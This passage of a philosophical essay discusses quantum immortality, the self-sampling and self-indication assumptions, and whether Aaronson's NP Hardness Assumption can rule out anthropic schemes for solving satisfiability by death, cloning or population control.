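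Papineau argues that it is a mistake to carry the survivor's certainty back to the time before the run, which he calls premature renormalisation. He also argues that if an outcome is valuable because it contains your future experiences, an outcome without them must be worth less. Paul Tappenden replied in 2004 that even if people should use branch weights in ordinary cases, it does not follow that they should when some branches contain no future self. Mallah answers that events in one branch cannot physically affect another, so a death in one branch cannot increase the measure of a survivor in another.

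Carroll's more intuitive version of the point is that after a split, your future selves are different people, and the gains of one do not compensate another for a loss. Wallace objects that if being unable to experience death were a reason not to expect it, nobody should expect to die in a single world either. O'Brien thinks the two cases differ because only many-worlds guarantees that someone continues the experience. He also notes that Wallace, whose work is the best-known attempt to derive quantum probabilities from rational choice, does not claim to have a decisive argument against the immortalists.

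### Choosing before the run

Aaronson observes in his lecture that most people do not accept that, when making decisions, they may ignore the futures in which they die. A patient who followed that rule would choose an operation with a 1% survival rate that cures him completely over one with a 99% survival rate that leaves him with mild pain.

The same comparison applies to a computation. Let the user's remaining life be worth L and the answer V, and count a branch without him as worth nothing. If he values each branch in proportion to its weight, running the machine is worth 2⁻ⁿ(L + V), and not running it is worth L. With 20 variables, he should run it only if the answer is worth more than 1,048,575 times his remaining life, even before counting the loss to other people. If he considers only branches in which he survives, he compares L + V with L, and should run it for an answer of any positive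 value. Two users who differ in this way may still agree on all the physics and on what a survivor would see.

Device failures matter even to the second user. The philosopher David Lewis warned that if many-worlds guarantees survival, it would mostly leave people injured, ill and alone. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) replies that the problem is about which later person counts as you, and uses Robert Nozick's theory that it is whoever continues you most closely. But a theory of identity does not change the proportions among survivors. With 40 variables and a failure rate of one in a million, nearly everyone who survives does so because the device failed, and such a failure could leave them badly hurt. Turchin's *Forever and Again* (2018) defends a version of quantum immortality but warns that it is one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because the likely result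 is serious and lasting injury.

### What the mortalists may have to accept

O'Brien argues that the mortalists' position has a drawback that some of them have not noticed. He is criticizing people who like many-worlds for its simplicity. They accept the quantum state and little else, and want to explain personal identity and rational choice without adding anything fundamental.

O'Brien separates the question of what will happen, which is answered by branch weight, from the question of which futures you should expect to find yourself in. He treats the second as conditional on your survival. He compares it with asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one. Futures in which you have no child are irrelevant to that question, even if they are much more likely. An immortalist can therefore accept the standard quantum probabilities and still ignore branches without survivors when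 thinking about her own experience. She may also refuse to take part because of what it would do to her family.

O'Brien thinks a mortalist needs an extra claim, about identity or about value, to show that the person running it is wrong to expect to see the answer. The claim about identity is another of David Lewis's ideas, that a person who splits was several people all along, with a shared past. On this view, you are already one of those people before the run, and almost certainly one who will die. But this requires a fact about which of them you are that no physical or psychological description contains. Carroll denies that people have an essence that could supply such a fact, and Wallace suspects there is no fact about whether Lewis's account is right.

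The second option is to say that it is irrational to care only about branches in which you have experiences. O'Brien says Wallace's derivation of quantum probabilities cannot show this, because it starts from a set of outcomes that people have already agreed to value. The mortalist would have to add another rule of rationality, and a supporter of many-worlds who wants as few assumptions as possible may be reluctant to add one.

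This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved the immortalists irrational. But a mortalist doesn't need such a proof to refuse to run the machine. He can refuse because he cares about the branches in which he dies, just as he can care about what happens to his children after his death. O'Brien's argument leaves the immortalist's preferences consistent but gives nobody else a reason to adopt them.

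O'Brien also tries to show that immortalism would be easier to live with. He imagines a society that learns its power stations should have destroyed it many times in the past twenty years, painlessly and without warning. People are terrified at first, but decades pass peacefully and most come to expect to survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign of what people really value. However, the story includes only the survivors. In nearly all the branches that began with the same people, everyone is dead and so nobody could change their mind. He acknowledges this objection and replies that if there is no objectively right attitude, the survivors cannot be getting it wrong.

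### Is survival evidence for many worlds?

A person who did not expect to survive could still treat survival as evidence for many-worlds. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) separates two claims in Tegmark's paper: that an experiment can distinguish many-worlds from its rivals, and that surviving it counts in favour of many-worlds. Tegmark calculated that someone who survived ten rounds at even odds could rule out single-outcome theories with about 99.9% confidence. By the same reasoning, surviving a 20-variable computation would favour many-worlds by about a million to one.

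Papineau denies that survival would favour many-worlds at all. The survivor learns that he himself survived, not only that somebody did. Many-worlds guarantees a survivor, but on Papineau's view it makes him no more likely to be that survivor than a rival theory does. Both theories then give the evidence the same chance, about one in a million, so the odds between them do not change.

Mallah reaches the same result by counting people. Suppose 200 people in a population of ten billion go through one round at even odds. Whether there is one world or many, about 100 survive, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of these survivors is about 100 in ten billion. Surviving is therefore no evidence for many worlds. Mallah makes an exception for someone who was the only observer ever to exist and who lived for a long time after surviving many rounds. Even that person should not try again,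 because another round would halve his remaining measure.

O'Brien's concern is that the same objection would rule out a popular explanation in cosmology. Physical constants seem to fall within the narrow ranges that allow life, and many people explain this by supposing that there are many universes with different constants. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes do not make it any more likely that this one would allow life. Papineau's argument has the same structure, although he, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for the cosmological explanation. Mallah's counting suggests one way to accept that explanation and still reject Tegmark's. A single universe with the wrong constants would contain no observers, whereas a single world in which the experimenter dies would still contain many other people.

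Even if survival did count as evidence, the survivor could never convince anyone else, as Tegmark stresses. Her colleagues were never at risk, so on either theory they had the same small chance of seeing her survive.

### Does many-worlds make any difference?

The formula for imperfect equipment gives the same result whether there is one world or many. Many-worlds adds only the guarantee that a survivor exists somewhere, and that guarantee depends on how the computer guesses. If it uses an ordinary pseudorandom program with a fixed starting number, nearly every branch tests the same assignment, and if that assignment is wrong, hardly any branch contains a survivor.

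Other kinds of universe could provide almost the same guarantee. Turchin argues that quantum immortality needs only a very large universe, not a branching one. If ten million exact copies of the user on distant planets each guessed independently at a 20-variable formula, the chance that at least one was right would be about 99.99%. Mallah uses a similar universe to argue against the immortalists. A user on one of those planets has only one body, and a copy's lucky guess elsewhere would not make the run any safer for him. Mallah argues that the same is true of branches, because in both cases most copies die and the survivors gain nothing from their deaths.

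## Could copies or descendants replace death, and what would that say about anthropic reasoning?

In the original procedure, the user dies in every branch where the guess is wrong, so only the branch with the right guess contains an observer. Adding observers to that branch might have the same effect without anyone dying, if people should expect to find themselves where there are more people. Philosophers disagree about whether people should expect this.

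### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should count your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

God's Coin Toss, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates two people, one with red hair and one with green. If it lands tails, he creates only a red-haired person. You know all this, and you see in a mirror that your hair is red. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

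Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. You had a 1/2 chance of having red hair if the coin landed heads and were certain to have it if the coin landed tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Adding SIA doubles the initial weight of heads, because heads creates twice as many people. This cancels the effect of seeing your red hair, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Aaronson compares SIA to a warehouse of souls, where yours is more likely to get a body if more bodies are available.

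Each rule has an awkward consequence. SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. About 60 billion people have lived before him. A random human is a thousand times more likely to have his place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion, so the 5% becomes 98%. Ken Olum argues in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that SIA cancels this shift, because the larger population was a thousand times more likely to include him. But if two theories of physics are equally plausible and one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA favours that theory by a trillion to one before anyone does an experiment.

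### Copying yourself after a right guess

*Computational Complexity and the Anthropic Principle* (Aaronson, 2006) describes a version of the procedure in which nobody dies. The user makes 2²ⁿ copies of himself, all with his memories, if his guess is right, and does nothing if it is wrong. The copying need not take exponentially many steps. He makes two copies, which travel ten billion light-years apart and make two copies each, and so on for 2n rounds. The copies never run out of room because the universe's expansion is accelerating.

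With 20 variables and one solution, a right guess leads to 2⁴⁰ copies, or about 1.1 trillion. The odds against a right guess are ordinarily about a million to one. SIA multiplies the weight of a right guess by the number of people who would then be in the user's position, so the odds become about a million to one in favour. Anyone who wakes after the run should therefore be almost certain that the screen shows a satisfying assignment, even before looking at it.

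Before the run, the same user would have given the ordinary odds, even under SIA, because exactly one person is waiting for it to start whether the guess turns out right or wrong. He therefore puts the odds at a million to one that the guess will be wrong, knowing that whoever wakes up will be just as confident that it was right, even though nobody learns anything about the formula in between.

In a single world that contains only the user and his copies, SSA gives no such boost. Whether the run leaves one person or a trillion, everyone is in the same position, so the chance of a right guess stays at one in 1,048,576. The result depends on the reference class, the group of observers you imagine yourself drawn from. If it includes eight billion bystanders, a random observer is very unlikely to be the user after a wrong guess, but is 99% likely to be one of his copies after a right one. SSA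 then gives odds of about 7,600 to one in favour of a right guess.

If all branches are real, SSA agrees with SIA even without bystanders. One branch contains 1.1 trillion copies and the other 1,048,575 contain one user each, so nearly all the observers who actually exist are in the branch with the right guess. A commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 17* (2008) suggested that many-worlds supports SIA for this reason. The calculation treats every copy as equally likely to be you, which a supporter of branch weights might not accept.

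### Having descendants after a wrong guess

Aaronson also described a version that works under SSA. Adam and Eve, the first two people, guess an assignment and resolve to have no children if it is right and 2²ⁿ descendants if it is wrong. They then consider how surprising it would be to find themselves at the beginning of human history.

If the guess is right, Adam and Eve are the only people who will ever exist, so a random person is certain to be one of them. If it is wrong, the chance is only about one in 2³⁹. For 20 variables, this difference turns odds of a million to one against a right guess into odds of about 524,000 to one in favour. Under SIA, Adam and Eve are more likely to exist if the guess is wrong, because it leads to far more people, and this cancels the effect.

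| Rule | Cloning, after the run | Adam and Eve, before checking |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, one world | a million to one against | 524,000 to one in favour |
| SIA | a million to one in favour | a million to one against |
| SSA, all branches real | a million to one in favour | a million to one against |

*Odds that a 20-variable guess is right, if the formula has one solution and there are no bystanders.*

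SSA has an even stranger effect if the couple do not know whether the formula has a solution. Suppose they think one solution and no solution are equally likely. If there is no solution, their guess will be wrong and a huge population will follow, so SSA gives them odds of about 524,000 to one that a solution exists before they have guessed anything. They seem to learn a mathematical fact from their family plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example from physics, in which a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of some physical constant is even and guarantee its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. The same reasoning makes people nearly certain that the digit is even.

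The couple come from Bostrom's paper, where Adam wants food rather than a satisfying assignment. He and Eve resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer passes their cave that morning. The chance of this is ordinarily one in ten thousand, but under SSA Adam can be nearly certain that the deer will come. In another example, Quantum Joe, who is alone in the universe, builds a device that outputs a random digit and makes ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. Under SSA, the odds that it will be zero are about 1,100 to one, although Joe knows that the physical chance is 10%. Bostrom stipulates that many-worlds is false in this example.

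Bostrom does not think Adam has any power over deer. If Adam had tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would have come. He would have been rational but mistaken, because he did not know, as later people do, that he would have descendants. Bostrom adds that a rule of probability can mislead a few people in very unusual positions and still serve most people well. Even so, he calls the results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests that SSA may need a narrower reference class. If Adam's class did not include his descendants, their number would no longer affect his reasoning. Bostrom leaves open whether a narrower rule could still support the reasoning in cosmology for which he wanted SSA.

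On his account, SSA would not help Adam and Eve solve satisfiability. If a million such couples tried it in separate universes, about one would guess right. The rest could quickly check their assignments and find them wrong. In the cloning version, one lucky run produces a trillion people who see a right answer, so after a million separate runs, nearly everyone who looked at a screen would see one.

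Bostrom imagines a future world government that faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each 90% likely, and resolves to increase the total number of humans who will ever live by an enormous factor for each burst that happens. Under SSA, it can then be confident that the bursts will not happen. A government could likewise resolve to increase the population if its guess at a solution to a formula is wrong. Bostrom replies that adopting such a plan would be a sign that the bursts will not happen but would not prevent them, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but does not cause it. He adds that people who accept SSA should consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will ever carry out the plan.

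### Copies that last ten seconds

The copies can be temporary. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as a computer program and buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one against. If he wins, his computer makes a trillion copies of him, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the win, and merges them back into one. If he loses, he wakes up without being copied.

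If each copy counts equally, he should expect to wake up a winner at odds of about a thousand to one. But once the copies have merged, each branch contains one person, who has won in only one branch in a billion. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the person should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Applying SIA separately at each moment gives the same answers. As a forecast about one person, though, these answers break the ordinary laws of probability. Someone who has won will still have won ten seconds later, so the chance of having won cannot fall from 99.9% to one in a billion.

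Yudkowsky was unwilling to accept this, or to accept that people can steer their own futures by copying themselves. He also resisted a third option, that asking what "I" will experience next is meaningless. He noticed that quantum branching avoids the problem, because splitting one branch into a trillion leaves its total weight unchanged, but he did not know how to apply a similar rule to copies of a program.

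### Does computational hardness rule these arguments out?

In his 2006 talk, Aaronson asked when anthropic reasoning is valid, since everyone accepts some uses of it and rejects others. It is a good explanation of why the Earth is neither much closer to the Sun nor much further away, but a poor one of why the moon is round, even if your parents conceived you on a night when a round moon charmed them. Aaronson proposed a test based on the NP Hardness Assumption, which says that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Under this test, any use of anthropic reasoning that would make these problems easy must be a mistake. He concluded that the original procedure and the cloning version both misuse anthropic reasoning.

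The difficulty is deciding what counts as solving a problem. Aaronson says the assumption refers directly to experience, to the computations you could actually perform. He has also stated it with explicit numbers, as the assumption that no physical procedure can decide with probability at least 2/3, within 10⁸⁰ seconds as experienced by the user, whether any given network of 10⁸ points contains 10⁷ that are all linked to each other.

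If "probability" means the share of runs that succeed, or the total weight of the branches where they do, none of the schemes violates the assumption. With 20 variables, each succeeds about one time in a million. An anthropic rule that leads the user to expect a right answer may be a bad rule, but it doesn't make the problem easier. If "probability" means the share of later observers who see a right answer, the cloning version does violate the assumption. But this reading assumes we have already decided which observers to count, which the test was supposed to settle.

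I think the evidence favours the first reading. Repeated public failures of algorithms and machines have led computer scientists to believe that NP-complete problems are hard. Those failures are not evidence about what a lone survivor or a trillion copies should have expected. In *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019), Aaronson notes many ways to solve such problems "implicitly", for example by making the answer one component of a superposition that the user cannot read out. In this sense, the branch with the right guess contains the answer whether or not anyone makes copies there.

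The test also doesn't need complexity theory. Twenty gas molecules all gather in the left half of a box about as rarely as a random guess satisfies a formula with 20 variables and only one solution. If making a trillion copies of yourself whenever this happens gives you good reason to expect it, then you also have good reason to expect a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable can reject the cloning argument without knowing any complexity theory. Accepting it leaves no special reason to object when the unlikely event is a correct guess.

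Even if we accept the test, we still don't know which premise to give up, because SIA fails the cloning version and SSA fails Adam and Eve. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument and some stranger conclusions. That is a reason to give up SSA, but SIA still fails the cloning version. In his lecture, Aaronson told committed Bayesians to pick one and "swallow the consequences either way".

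One could also deny that anyone could produce so many observers. An expanding universe provides room for the copies but not the matter to make them. For 100 variables, the scheme requires 2²⁰⁰ people. At 70 kilograms each, their total mass would be about 10⁶² kilograms, hundreds of millions of times that of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Smaller copies would only delay the problem, because each extra variable quadruples the number required. If physics limits the number of observers, both rules could pass the test for large formulas, though their results for 20 variables would be just as odd.

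### Rules that might avoid both results

A rule based on branch weight gives the ordinary odds in both cases if a person's copies divide his weight among them. The trillion copies then have a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the user should expect a wrong guess. Adam and Eve do not divide their weight with their descendants, who are different people. One commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* proposed a similar rule for the lottery, under which copying would leave the chance of winning at one in a billion. But copies within one branch each have that branch's full weight, so quantum mechanics alone does not require them to divide it. Mallah's rule, which goes by the amount of consciousness that has an experience, counts against the original procedure because death reduces that amount. Copying would presumably increase it, so his rule does not seem to count against the cloning version.

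Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed conditioning on everything you know, including every memory, instead of treating yourself as a random observer. You ask how likely it was that somebody with exactly those memories would exist. Adam and Eve then get the ordinary odds, since they exist whether or not the guess is right. Perfect copies don't change the odds either, because one person with the user's memories exists in any case.

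That changes once the copies have different experiences. Suppose everyone who wakes up tosses a coin 60 times. Any particular sequence of results is about a trillion times more likely to occur somewhere if a trillion people toss than if only one does. On Neal's rule, the odds then go from a million to one against a right guess to a million to one in favour, whatever the results.

Under updateless decision theory, the user chooses a policy in advance using only the ordinary chances, so he doesn't need to work out how likely he is to be a particular copy. Suppose he must decide before the run whether everyone who wakes up will bet a dollar, at even odds, that the guess was right. If he cares about the total winnings, he should accept, because a one-in-a-million chance that a trillion people each win a dollar is worth about a million dollars. He should refuse if he cares about the average, because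 he will almost certainly lose a dollar. He gives the guess the same one-in-a-million chance in both cases. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) uses chocolate bars to make the similar point that a person who values the average would not give up a bar now so that one copy could have two if he wins.

A commenter on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* defended this approach by saying that nothing constrains anthropic beliefs without a decision theory, and that beliefs should "pay rent in decision making". The approach passes Aaronson's test because it never treats a right guess as likely, but it turns the disagreement into one about preferences. A user who cares only about branches in which he survives will still choose to run the original procedure, and no theorem about computation can show that he is wrong to care only about those. Another commenter, who had worked on copying puzzles since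 1997, gave up on probabilities of future experience and favoured the updateless approach, but could not see how to translate ordinary human preferences into it. Twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress.

### How secure is the assumption?

The NP Hardness Assumption has considerable support but no proof. In 2006 Aaronson cited half a century of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, along with the limit on quantum search. Quantum methods that exploit a problem's structure do well on some examples but almost as badly as classical methods on others. Aaronson expects physicists will eventually see the assumption much as they see the ban on faster-than-light signalling.

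The mathematical part of the case has weakened a little. In 2019 Aaronson wrote that "dozens of layers" of difficulty separated known algorithms from a proof that P equals NP, and that breaching even the first one or two would be the highlight of someone's career. The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks like such a breach, though P versus NP is still open.

If P turned out to equal NP, the assumption would be false and Aaronson's test would no longer exclude anything, but Adam's confidence about the deer would be just as strange. Aaronson has suggested separating the physical part of the assumption from the mathematical part. A better test would use only the physical part, which is that no physical process can search an unstructured list exponentially faster than checking its entries one by one. This is a theorem for quantum computers, and it would remain true even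 if P equalled NP.
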